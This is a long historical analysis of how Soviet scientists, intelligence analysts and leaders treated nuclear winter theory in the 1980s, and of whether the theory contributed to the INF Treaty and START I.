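Aleksandrov became the best-known Soviet speaker on nuclear winter. He spoke at a forum in the US Senate in December 1983 and joined a scientific meeting at the Vatican the following month. American colleagues liked him and had him to stay. In the Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016), MacCracken recalls inviting Aleksandrov to brunch with local clergy. He says a man in Moscow called "Uncle Yuri", presumably from the KGB, wanted to hear about it afterwards. American agencies were suspicious too, and regularly questioned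 the people who worked with Aleksandrov.

In late March 1985 Aleksandrov flew to Spain to address a Córdoba conference of towns that had banned nuclear weapons. Soviet embassy officials met him at Madrid airport and took him to the embassy for about half an hour. The Córdoba city driver who then collected him said that Aleksandrov urgently asked to go to a bar and was drunk within ten minutes. A conference organiser relayed this account to Revkin, and it surprised Americans who knew Aleksandrov as a man of great self-control.

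He disappeared in Madrid on 31 March, on his way home. According to Tarko, he had felt unwell, embassy staff put him in a hotel, and he went out for a walk and did not return. He was due to defend his doctoral dissertation about three weeks later, and his wife was seriously ill. She and his mother wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy asking for help, and Kennedy received their letter in February 1986.

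Suggested explanations for his disappearance range from defection to murder. Some Soviet commentators hinted that Americans had silenced him. In 2016 Revkin thought him "almost assuredly dead", while MacCracken said that nobody knew what had happened or why. Without evidence of who was responsible, if anyone was, the disappearance cannot show whether his research was honest or what Soviet leaders thought of it.

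### Pre-emption and victory

Soviet military doctrine gave officials a strong reason to resist the idea of nuclear winter. It called for pre-emption, or striking first when the enemy seems about to attack. In 1971 the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, wrote that Soviet forces must be able to thwart a surprise attack with rapid, crushing strikes on the enemy's nuclear missiles and troops, and then win. In 1979 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, Chief of the General Staff, still wrote that victory was possible. Soviet officials also denied that a nuclear war could stay limited.

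The party had once punished a leader for suggesting that nobody could win a nuclear war. In March 1954 Georgi Malenkov, the head of the government, warned that such a war would destroy world civilisation. Nikita Khrushchev and his allies overruled him, and by late April Malenkov was saying instead that it would ruin capitalism. After he fell from power in 1955, the party journal *Kommunist* attacked the belief that the enemy would not dare to use its bombs because doing so would be suicide. The journal objected on political grounds that people who believed this would become less vigilant.

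By the 1970s Soviet leaders could speak more freely about how destructive nuclear weapons were. Leonid Brezhnev declared in 1974 that the world's weapons could destroy every living thing several times over, while his government went on building missiles. Because Soviet leaders had long warned of catastrophe while preparing for war, public warnings about nuclear winter in the 1980s are weak evidence of any change in military thinking.

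Fear of smoke also restrains pre-emption less than any other kind of attack, because a leader who expects an enemy strike within the hour already expects smoke from that strike. Soviet planners did not necessarily intend the kind of strike that would produce the most smoke. According to the General Staff's classified journal in the 1960s, the aim was to destroy the enemy's ability to wage war, not to reduce the country to ruins.

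### The intelligence assessment of December 1984

Working-level staff at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Energy's intelligence staff agreed on the secret assessment. Most of their information came from scientists, diplomats, the foreign press and a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. They acknowledged they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed.

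The analysts judged that the main purpose of the research so far was political. Soviet scientists used it to persuade Western scientists, and through them the public and politicians, that the United States had too many weapons and needed no new ones. The research also gave the Soviet Union access to American computers and climate models. The analysts contrasted the certainty of Soviet public statements with the doubts Soviet scientists admitted in private, and said that Western scientists were "amazed at this kind of intellectual dishonesty".

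Some Soviet claims were extreme. Moiseev wrote in August 1984 that 100 to 150 megatons exploded over major cities would be enough to "ensure the end of life on earth". The TTAPS calculations for a 100-megaton attack did not support this.

A low threshold also suited Soviet strategy because it would weaken NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first and increase the importance of conventional forces, in which the Soviet bloc outnumbered NATO.

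Velikhov said he had personally given briefings on nuclear winter to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov and Ogarkov, who had recently lost his post as Chief of the General Staff. The analysts believed that leaders had been briefed, but their source for these three names was Velikhov, who had an interest in making his project seem important. The assessment does not record what he told the three men or how they responded.

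The analysts had noticed no significant military interest and found no secret research. They still assumed, reasonably, that planners were interested, since any planner would want to know what Soviet strikes and American retaliation would do to the Soviet climate.

The analysts expected that nuclear winter research alone would not change Soviet weapons policy, because the science was not yet convincing and, more important, Soviet leaders saw no sign that the United States was changing its own forces. In Washington, Weinberger was unwilling to assume that Soviet leaders feared the effects of the smoke, and each government could treat the other's inaction as a reason to do nothing.

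The analysts also thought that Soviet doctrine would influence how officials judged the science. The doctrine emphasised a massive pre-emptive strike, which would be suicidal if the theory was right. Switching to small strikes would not help, because Soviet planners doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war small. Accepting the theory would therefore mean giving up the strategy, so the analysts expected officials to demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof", which scientists probably could not provide.

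This is a plausible account of how an armed force might avoid an unwelcome finding. Nobody could burn a hundred cities as an experiment, so anyone could always ask for more proof. But the analysts were predicting how officials would behave, and they quoted no Soviet official who had considered the evidence and rejected it on these grounds. The same reasoning applies to the Pentagon, where Weinberger considered American policy sound however severe the effect proved.

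Prevailing winds would carry smoke from the United States and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than smoke from Soviet cities would reach the United States, so a Soviet first strike would do somewhat more harm to the attacker than an American one. This difference in timing might not matter for long, since the National Research Council expected the smoke to spread across most of the Atlantic in about three days. The analysts had a more lasting concern about Soviet farming because it was less varied, more concentrated geographically and more exposed to bad weather.

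They considered what Soviet leaders might do if they became convinced that nuclear winter was a real danger. Moscow might move towards smaller and more accurate warheads, use non-nuclear warheads against some targets, or choose targets that would burn less. It might also put more effort into conventional forces, directed-energy weapons or genetically engineered biological weapons, which would also be dangerous to their user.

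### Looking for signs of belief

The analysts thought larger food stocks and a bigger role for Hydromet, the state weather and climate service, could be signs of growing concern. They also thought senior officials would approve experiments with large fires only if they became more worried. The table adds the changes in weapons and targeting that the analysts expected from leaders who had accepted the theory.

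| Possible sign | What happened |
|---|---|
| Civil defence plans and food stocks for about a year, instead of about 30 days | No increase has come to light |
| A larger role for Hydromet | Its head, Yuri Izrael, published a paper in 1985 that relied largely on TTAPS |
| Experiments with large fires | Moiseev said in October 1984 that they cost too much; Gouré had found no results by 1986 |
| Smaller, more accurate warheads and less flammable targets | The trend in warheads had begun earlier; no change in targeting has come to light |

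Izrael's paper is the closest match, but a poor one. Scientists from Hydromet, which he directed, had already presented work on nuclear war at Erice in August 1984, before the analysts finished writing. The analysts also expected Hydromet to compete with the Computing Centre for money and prestige whether or not the leadership was alarmed, so his paper need not be a sign of alarm.

Gouré found no public sign by mid-1986 that nuclear winter had affected Soviet civil defence, strategy or targeting. Soviet military and civil defence publications ignored it. Since food reserves and war plans were secret, some preparations could have escaped notice. Stockpiling enough food to feed the population for a year would have been harder to hide than a new instruction to planners.

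### Gouré's reports for the Pentagon

Leon Gouré worked for Science Applications International Corporation, a defence contractor, and the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for both of his reports. He relied on published material and conversations with Soviet scientists. Like the intelligence analysts, he concluded that the Soviet Union was using nuclear winter mainly to strengthen Western opposition to American weapons.

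Gouré argued that Soviet scientists had failed to share data. In November 1983 Sagan had asked them for measurements from large fires and Soviet atmospheric nuclear tests, and for the kinds of war they considered likely, but they did not provide this information. Gouré pointed out that the country had plenty of fires to study, including 275 that burned almost simultaneously near Chita, in Siberia, in 1976. Soviet scientists could not publish secret test results or war plans, however seriously they took the problem, but their failure to share data on forest fires is harder to explain.

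His better evidence was the difference between what Soviet officials told foreigners and what they told their own people. In Washington in December 1983, Velikhov called protection against nuclear weapons "unreal". In July 1984, a Soviet journal instructed civil defence teachers to give people confidence in the armed forces and civil defence, and not to let knowledge of the weapons' effects "morally disarm our people before the aggressor".

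Editors altered at least one scientist's warning for Soviet readers. At the Moscow conference in May 1983, the physicist Lev Feoktistov said that American bombs could burn all the forests in the Soviet Union and that the ash would cloud the sun for everyone on Earth. An English-language supplement printed this warning, but the Russian text in the Academy's journal included only the claim that the bombs could burn ten million square kilometres of forest.

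Gouré was less dismissive in his second report. He acknowledged "the honest dedication of some of the Soviet scientists" and blamed the weakness of the published work mainly on politics and secrecy. Soviet publicity about nuclear winter was declining by then. Velikhov had turned his attention to the American missile defence programme, and after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 Soviet commentators talked more about radiation. When American models began to show milder cooling, some Soviet writers dismissed the results as "nuclear optimism" or suggested that the Pentagon had ordered them.

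### The claim that the KGB promoted the theory

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000, later claimed that the KGB had promoted nuclear winter. This is believable as a claim about publicity, because the Soviet state ran a large campaign, chose who could travel abroad and watched those who did. The CIA has withheld eight pages of the 1984 assessment, in the part that includes an annex on the Soviet nuclear winter network.

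The chronology counts against any claim that the KGB invented the theory. Crutzen and Birks identified the smoke problem in 1982 through their own work, and the TTAPS group added it to research already under way. The American analysts, who were looking for Soviet manipulation, found that Soviet research on nuclear winter began in 1983 and took almost all its ideas, data and models from the United States. An internal Livermore study in August 1983 also found substantial cooling.

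Aleksandrov's contacts do not supply the missing evidence. Revkin interviewed more than 20 of Aleksandrov's American colleagues, and none had evidence that he did anything illegal or covert, though they assumed that he reported what he learned to the Soviet authorities, as Soviet visitors normally did. Tretyakov's account was also retrospective, and without documents from the time it does not show that KGB officers changed Western scientists' findings. Even if the Soviet government promoted the theory, that would not show that Soviet officials invented it or that it was wrong.

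### Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group

Soviet officials could not fully control how people used the idea of nuclear winter. In *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, the historian Rubinson (2014) found that it affected both sides of the Iron Curtain. In the Soviet Union, the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group, used it against the government. One member, the dissident Vladimir Brodsky, presented nuclear winter as a danger that mattered more than ideology and joined demonstrations to publicise it. The authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism" and imprisoned him, according to Knoblauch's (2014) review of Rubinson's article.

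The dissidents complained that the government warned foreigners about nuclear winter but told its own citizens little. Rubinson argues that this secrecy strengthened a belief that the state did not care about its people, and that nuclear winter became "a symbol of free speech and free information".

Tarko and Gouré disagree about the quality of the Soviet research, but both support the complaint. Tarko remembers only brief notes in the national newspapers, usually based on Western sources, and no popular book. Gouré found somewhat more, including a long article in *Izvestiya* in July 1984, but agreed that most of the material was for foreigners. So the Soviet public heard about nuclear winter, but far less than Western audiences did.

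It is less clear how much the protests achieved. Knoblauch suggests that they had some effect, and notes that International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 while Brodsky was in prison. But that organisation had an officially approved Soviet branch and had begun work before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, so its prize is weak evidence of Brodsky's influence. His trial shows that the authorities would not tolerate his activism, but not that it led them to change any military policy.

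### Propaganda and belief

Several Soviet scientists seem to have taken the danger seriously. MacCracken and other Americans sensed that Aleksandrov sincerely wanted peace and thought that publicising nuclear winter might press both superpowers to disarm. Tarko recalls that Moiseev was shocked in Helsinki in September 1983, when Aleksandrov showed him a graph of the predicted cooling. Tarko's memory is not exact, since he describes Helsinki as Aleksandrov's first talk on the subject, but Aleksandrov had spoken about it at Erice a month earlier.

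Soviet scientists also disagreed with one another, which suggests that not all of them regarded the work as mere publicity. At a meeting with American scientists in Moscow in August 1984, Moiseev treated the main question as settled. Mikhail Budyko, a climatologist, replied that more research was needed and that small changes in a model could greatly change its results. Another Soviet specialist, Kirill Kondratyev, thought that Aleksandrov's group had gone far beyond what its limited work justified. Two months later even Moiseev told a meeting in Paris that the hardest problem was finding out how much soot there would be.

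Moiseev and Aleksandrov may have believed in the danger while exaggerating how certain it was. It was dishonest to keep publicising results they knew were too severe, but a scientist who thinks a milder disaster is still likely may do this to get attention. The CIA analysts noted that Soviet scientists were not the only ones who overstated their conclusions.

The evidence that political and military leaders believed the research is much weaker. Warning foreigners about nuclear winter required little of the Soviet government and embarrassed the United States. Storing a year's food, giving up pre-emption or retiring missiles would have required sacrifices, and there is no evidence that the government did any of these things because of nuclear winter in the years when the publicity was greatest. Leaders might have believed the research and still wanted their missiles to deter an American attack.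 They might also have thought a severe winter too unlikely to matter, or given it no thought after Velikhov's briefing.

Ustinov died in December 1984 and Gromyko left the foreign ministry in July 1985, by which time none of the three men Velikhov said he had briefed still held the same post. Velikhov remained influential, and by 1986 Revkin was describing him as a close confidant of Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985. Gorbachev later said that warnings of nuclear winter had affected him.

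## Whether nuclear winter contributed to the arms reductions of 1987 to 1991

Gorbachev led the Soviet Union when it and the United States first agreed to destroy nuclear missiles, so his remarks are central to the dispute over whether nuclear winter affected policy. Alan Robock of Rutgers University and other climate scientists made the strong form of the claim in 2007, writing that the end of the arms race "can be traced back" to the public debate over nuclear winter. *Did Nuclear Winter End the Arms Race?* (2008), a post on a blog about Soviet history, quotes this passage and calls the claim one of the least plausible explanations for the end of the Cold War. The blogger asks why nuclear winter should have made the difference when scientists had been warning about nuclear war since the 1940s.

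The weak form is that nuclear winter was one of several reasons Gorbachev wanted to disarm. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) come closer to this form in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, where they write that the theory "helped to end" the arms race. A draft with tracked changes shows that they changed "saved" in the title to "helped save". They were judging the influence of their own field, and one of them, Brian Toon, also co-wrote TTAPS.

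The strong claim is true only if the science explains when the reductions came and why both governments agreed to them. The weak claim requires only that Gorbachev believed the warnings and that they made him more willing to disarm.

### The INF Treaty and START I

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles included the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and threatened Western Europe, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles that the United States had stationed there in response. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) puts the total at 2,611 missiles. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*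 (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that an American official told the Senate that checking their destruction would have been too intrusive.

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the negotiations, gives its main limits:

| What the treaty limited | Maximum for each side |
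|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Counted warheads | 6,000 |
| Counted warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 |
| Counted warheads on heavy land-based missiles | 1,540 |

The last limit affected only the Soviet Union, which had to give up half of its 308 SS-18 missiles, each carrying ten warheads. In separate declarations, each side promised to deploy no more than 880 nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but the treaty provided no way to check this.

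"Counted" warheads were fewer than real ones. A bomber that carried only gravity bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. The first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although a B-52 could carry twenty of these missiles. The Soviet Union had a similar allowance but planned to deploy fewer cruise missiles. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that under these rules the United States could deploy about 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380.

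According to von Hippel's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026), the United States held about 12,000 strategic warheads in 1985 and the Soviet Union about 10,000. On paper, therefore, START I cut the combined total by 45 per cent, from 22,000 to 12,000. By the Soviet estimate, the real total would have been about 15,700, a cut of less than 30 per cent.

### Gorbachev's recollections

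In an interview with the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov on 23 August 1994, Gorbachev recalled how he felt when he took charge of the Soviet nuclear "button" in 1985. He said there had been no drama, because he already knew how much destructive power the country had built up. He said one-thousandth of it could destroy every living thing on Earth, and that he "knew the report on 'nuclear winter'". The historian Vladislav Zubok quotes the interview in an essay for *Boston Review*.

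This is good evidence that he had heard of the theory, but he did not identify the report or connect it with any decision. His figure of one-thousandth did not come from the climate research. A thousandth of the Soviet stockpile was a few dozen warheads, and no study had found that so few could end life on Earth. His claim is closer to Brezhnev's 1974 warning that the world's weapons could kill everything several times over.

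In the same interview, Gorbachev said that the reformers he had put in charge of nuclear matters already knew the scientists' conclusions, but that some of them came to him "in a state of shock" after they had to take personal responsibility by signing nuclear documents themselves.

Gorbachev made a more direct claim in September 2000, when the journalist Mark Hertsgaard interviewed him for Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000). He said that Russian and American models had shown that nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us" to act. Robock and his colleagues rely on this statement and on Reagan's remarks about nuclear winter in February 1985.

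Gorbachev's statement deserves some weight because he was best placed to know his own motives. But he made it nearly thirteen years after the INF Treaty, when he was running an international environmental organisation. Hertsgaard had asked him whether the environment now needed steps as daring as those he had taken against the arms race, and nuclear winter was a natural link between the two subjects. Gorbachev did not say which of those steps nuclear winter had encouraged.

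Fifteen years later he stressed different reasons. In *If you don't get rid of nuclear weapons, then sooner or later*, an interview for *Der Spiegel*, Mohr and Schepp (2015) asked whether economic trouble had pushed him towards disarmament. He agreed that the cost of the arms race had played a role, but called political and ethical considerations decisive. He said the Chernobyl accident had given Soviet leaders "a rather precise idea" of what a nuclear war would do. He did not mention nuclear winter. Since the interviewers did not ask about it, his silence does not contradict what he said in 2000, but it suggests that the theory was not the first reason that came to mind.

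His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Zubok in 1999 that leading scientists had believed a nuclear disaster was possible, and that the leadership had understood disarmament was essential. Shevardnadze was speaking about nuclear danger in general and did not single out the climate.

### The scientists around Gorbachev

Yevgeny Velikhov could have told Gorbachev about the research himself. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Gorbachev on a visit to Britain, and he became a close adviser soon afterwards, according to von Hippel and colleagues. By then Velikhov had been promoting the Soviet research on nuclear winter for over a year.

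Velikhov's committee of scientists against the nuclear threat had three deputy chairmen. One, the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, presented a popular science programme on Soviet television and commented on nuclear winter from Moscow for American viewers in 1983. He drew attention to "Darkness", a poem about a dying, sunless Earth that Lord Byron wrote in the cold summer after the Tambora eruption. Another deputy, Roald Sagdeev, directed the Soviet Space Research Institute. After meeting Reagan in Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev brought Velikhov and Sagdeev into his inner group of advisers.

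Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who worked closely with this group, tells a story that shows how much freedom Velikhov had. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental organisation to set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, to show that outsiders could verify a test ban. Several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, disliked the idea. When Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov replied that the Americans had already arrived.

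The advice von Hippel describes was about nuclear testing, verification and missile defence. Velikhov and Sagdeev argued that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) with cheap countermeasures and did not need to copy it. Gorbachev adopted their view of the technology and called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in *Time* in September 1985. Von Hippel discusses nuclear winter briefly in his 2013 article but does not report that anyone used it to persuade Gorbachev. In his 2026 article for *Arms Control Today*, he credits the reductions to Gorbachev, Reagan and public protest, and does not mention nuclear winter. He had taken part in these events and thought that scientists had influenced them, so he had no obvious reason to understate the theory's influence.

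Soviet experts at least discussed the theory. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, an American television history, the Soviet analyst Alexei Arbatov recalled a "major influx of new ideas" in the early 1980s. He listed nuclear winter alongside the peace movement, the reports of international commissions, and doctors' warnings that medicine could not help after a nuclear war.

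Historians disagree about how much this discussion mattered. Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, the fullest history of the subject, concludes that the theory was plausible but did little to shape policy. Rubinson, whose work on the Moscow Trust Group stresses the theory's effect on dissidents, found that Congress largely ignored it while "some leaders" such as Gorbachev listened. Knoblauch reports that Rubinson lists the theory among the causes of the end of the Cold War, along with human rights, mutually assured destruction, democracy and Gorbachev's policy of openness, or glasnost. The two conclusions are compatible, because a leader can take a warning seriously and still do what he would have done without it.

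### Economic reform and Chernobyl

Zubok attributes Gorbachev's disarmament policy mainly to his plans for reform at home. Gorbachev had risen through the party in a farming region and had little to do with nuclear weapons until late in his career. He and his advisers believed that Brezhnev's effort to match American nuclear strength had held back the civilian economy. They could not raise living standards while the arms race continued. In 1986, while preparing for his second meeting with Reagan, in Reykjavik, Gorbachev told colleagues that the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race.

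Zubok attributes the reductions partly to a shortage of money, but the budget came under serious pressure only towards the end of 1988, after the INF Treaty. He gives more weight to Gorbachev's "new thinking", a set of ideas about shared security that also justified reform at home. Nuclear winter suited these ideas because smoke would harm capitalist and communist countries alike. But some Soviet analysts were already writing about "new thinking" in 1982 and 1983, and they could make the same case by citing fallout or the risk of accidental war.

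The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 spread radioactive material over large areas of the Soviet Union. The government had to mobilise troops and resettle many people, which reminded senior officials of the Second World War. Shevardnadze later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Gorbachev used it to discredit the heroic image of Soviet nuclear technology, and the authorities allowed a serious public debate about nuclear dangers for the first time.

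Later that year, former president Richard Nixon visited Moscow, and Gorbachev argued to him that if one country kept arming and the other did nothing, the armed country would still gain nothing. The weaker one, he said, could explode all its nuclear devices on its own territory, which would be suicide and "a slow killing for the adversary". Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, published the exchange in his 1993 memoir.

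This is close to Sagan's reasoning that nuclear explosions can ruin a country on which no bomb has fallen. But Gorbachev did not mention smoke or cold. "Slow killing" describes radioactive fallout better than nuclear winter, and he was speaking only a few months after Chernobyl. The conversation is therefore stronger evidence that the accident influenced him than that the climate models did.

Chernobyl may have been more persuasive than nuclear winter because it had happened. A Soviet reactor had contaminated Soviet land with no enemy involved, whereas the evidence for nuclear winter came mostly from computer models. However, the accident cannot explain how Gorbachev's policy began, because he had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the explosion.

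### Protest and the American search for advantage

On the American side, Lawrence Wittner argues in an essay in *Boston Review* that the antinuclear movement pushed the Reagan administration into arms control. Large protests against the new American missiles alarmed the governments of Western Europe, which pressed Washington to negotiate seriously. At home, a campaign to freeze both sides' nuclear arsenals won the backing of the Democratic Party. Congress would pay for only fifty of the two hundred MX missiles the administration wanted, and demanded progress on arms control in return. Reagan's campaign strategists considered public fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in the 1984 election.

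Protest also affected Moscow. In February 1987 Gorbachev decided to offer a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after months of insisting that any such deal must include limits on SDI. According to notes of a Politburo meeting, he described the new offer as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world".

Nuclear winter research might have contributed to the reductions indirectly by adding to the public's fear. Sagan hired a public relations firm and toured universities. In November 1983 tens of millions of Americans heard his warnings in a televised discussion after *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. But about a million people had gathered in New York to demand a nuclear freeze in June 1982, more than a year before Sagan announced the TTAPS results. Nobody has shown how many people joined the freeze movement, or stayed in it, because of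 the climate research.

Cameron is more sceptical about how far protest changed American aims. In his account, the Reagan and Bush administrations used START to improve the American nuclear position. By 1980 about 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, compared with 24 per cent of American ones. American negotiators called large land-based missiles the greatest threat to stability and pressed for deep cuts in them, while protecting new American submarine missiles, bombers and cruise missiles. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

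Cameron and Wittner both explain what the Americans did without relying on nuclear winter. They agree that protest helped bring about the opening American proposal for START. In April 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig advised Reagan to make a dramatic offer that would take the initiative away from the peace movement. Wittner thinks public pressure then turned the administration towards real disarmament, while Cameron thinks officials found a more acceptable way to describe a competitive policy. The limits in START I support Cameron on strategic weapons, since the Soviet Union gave way on almost every major issue except its right to keep mobile missiles.

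### Whether the dates fit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1966 | The American nuclear stockpile peaks |
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantles its own |
| May 1982 | Reagan proposes cutting ballistic missile warheads by at least a third |
| October to December 1983 | Sagan publicises nuclear winter and TTAPS appears in *Science* |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
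| 1985 or 1986 | The Soviet stockpile peaks |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| April 1986 | Chernobyl |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit |
| December 1987 | The INF Treaty |
| July 1991 | START I |

The dates rule out the strong claim for the United States. The American stockpile peaked about seventeen years before TTAPS and had already fallen by some 30 per cent by 1985. The basic terms of both treaties also predate the nuclear winter research. The INF Treaty extended Reagan's "zero option" of November 1981, and his START proposal of May 1982 already concentrated on large Soviet missiles. In April 1982 he had said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

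Some American officials had supported the zero option because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle missiles already in place in return for a promise about American missiles that did not yet exist. The main change after 1985 was that Moscow accepted it. If nuclear winter affected the treaties at all, it was most likely by making Gorbachev more willing to accept American terms.

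The timing of the Soviet reductions is consistent with the claim that nuclear winter research contributed to them, but it is weak evidence. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for two or three years after the first studies, then began to fall soon after Gorbachev took power. The timing therefore fits any motive he had for reductions, including economic reform. The year of the peak is also an outside estimate, because Russia has not published the figures.

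Robock and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union broke up only in 1991, too late to have ended the arms race. This is a fair objection to crediting the INF Treaty to the Soviet collapse, but not to crediting it to economic strain or Gorbachev's reforms, which began years earlier.

The Soviet collapse also matters for the later reductions. In 2007 Robock and his co-authors argued that the end of the Soviet Union did not change the rate at which warhead numbers fell. Von Hippel, however, describes a "precipitous fall" in the American stockpile in the early 1990s. He attributes its beginning mainly to decisions that Bush and Gorbachev made in autumn 1991 to get rid of most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Bush acted first because he was worried about the security of Soviet weapons as the country broke up. Levine (2015) argues in *Arms reduction and alternate Cold War histories*, a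 letter to *Physics Today*, that the Soviet collapse led to larger cuts than any earlier negotiation had considered. He also warns against assuming that if one event in such a complicated history had been different, everything else would have stayed the same. This warning applies as much to claims about nuclear winter as to the claims about arms treaties that he was criticising.

### Whether the treaties aimed at Sagan's threshold

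Sagan wanted the world's arsenals to fall below a threshold of roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. According to the Soviet analysis, START I would leave about 15,700 strategic warheads, about eight times the top of that range. Either superpower alone would still have had several times as many as Sagan thought might cause a catastrophe. The INF Treaty removed a few thousand warheads from service, out of a combined stockpile of about 60,000.

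Negotiators who wanted to reduce smoke would also have had reason to discuss the targeting of cities, the main source of smoke, but START I did not restrict targets. The disputes Cameron describes were about how many warheads each type of missile could carry, how to count cruise missiles and whether to allow mobile missiles. Sagan had recommended reducing the number of missiles that carried multiple warheads, and START I moved in that direction, but others had made the same case before TTAPS.

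Gorbachev's and Reagan's larger ambitions are easier to reconcile with a fear of nuclear winter. Gorbachev's plan of January 1986 would have reduced the arsenals below any possible threshold for nuclear winter, and at Reykjavik the two men came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. A leader might well want this because he feared nuclear winter, but also because he feared an accidental war or found nuclear weapons immoral, as both men did.

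The Reykjavik talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining tests of space-based missile defences to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. A leader who worried above all about nuclear winter might have conceded this in exchange for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev may have feared, as Sagan did, that missile defences would lead both sides to build more warheads, but he was still prepared to lose the deepest cuts ever proposed rather than accept SDI tests outside the laboratory.

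### Leaders and military staffs

Gorbachev disliked nuclear weapons and told Smirnov that, during an exercise simulating an American attack, he had refused to press the button "even for training purposes". Soviet officers did not share this dislike, and their case for disarmament was more practical. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Chief of the General Staff, and Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat, devised the plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 and persuaded Gorbachev to adopt it. Zubok explains that they thought the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, needed nuclear weapons to achieve its aims around the world. Abolition would also have left the Soviet Union with its advantage in conventional forces.

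The generals were much less happy with the concessions Gorbachev actually made. They resisted inspections on Soviet soil and the elimination of the SS-20. Senior officers protested when Gorbachev and Shevardnadze agreed in April 1987 to give up the SS-23, a new missile whose tested range of 450 kilometres put it outside the limits under negotiation. When Akhromeyev presented a more defensive military doctrine to the General Staff's academy, he heard muffled "cries of treason".

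Gorbachev overcame the military's opposition partly by luck. On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a young West German, flew a light aircraft from Finland to Moscow and landed beside the Kremlin. Gorbachev blamed the armed forces, and the defence minister resigned immediately. More than 150 officers faced trial and lost their posts, and by the end of 1988 Gorbachev had replaced almost the whole high command. He got his treaties by overruling and removing officers, which would have been less necessary if the climate research had persuaded them to value their missiles less.

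Soviet negotiating demands also suggest that military planners still thought about a first strike much as they had before the nuclear winter research. In 1979, Soviet planners had estimated that only about 300 of their missiles in silos would survive an American attack. In the START talks, they pressed for limits on accurate American weapons and held on to mobile missiles, which an attacker would struggle to find. They would have had less reason to fear a first strike if they had been confident that smoke would ruin any country that launched one. Cautious planners might have wanted these protections even if they accepted the theory, but they clearly did not rely on the theory alone.

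Gorbachev did not tell the armed forces to plan differently. After Reykjavik he told the Politburo that the country must keep its ability to retaliate and must not let "pacifist sentiments" spread among the troops. In Washington, the staff of the Joint Chiefs had also issued no new targeting guidance in response to nuclear winter. The available evidence for the theory's influence therefore concerns political leaders, chiefly Gorbachev.

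### What the archives could still show

Zubok and Wittner quote Soviet records from 1986 and 1987 in which Gorbachev gave the Politburo several reasons for disarmament, including the cost of the arms race, the danger from SDI, and world opinion. He did not mention the climate in the passages they quote. His statements about nuclear winter from 1994 and 2000 are recollections, and people often make their reasons for past decisions sound neater than they were at the time.

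The lack of references to nuclear winter in these records is only moderate evidence against the weak claim. Zubok and Wittner chose short passages from a much larger collection, and neither was mainly looking for such references. Gorbachev may also have thought that economic and political arguments would do more to convince his colleagues. It is plausible that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened his dislike of nuclear weapons, but nobody has shown that it changed a particular decision.

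A document from 1985 to 1987 could change that, ideally a briefing paper from Velikhov with Gorbachev's comments on it, or a record of Gorbachev citing the danger to the climate as a reason for a specific concession, such as giving up half the SS-18s. Such papers can survive. When von Hippel and a colleague visited the physicist Andrei Sakharov in February 1987 to talk about SDI, the KGB recorded the conversation and translated it for Gorbachev. A historian later gave von Hippel a copy.

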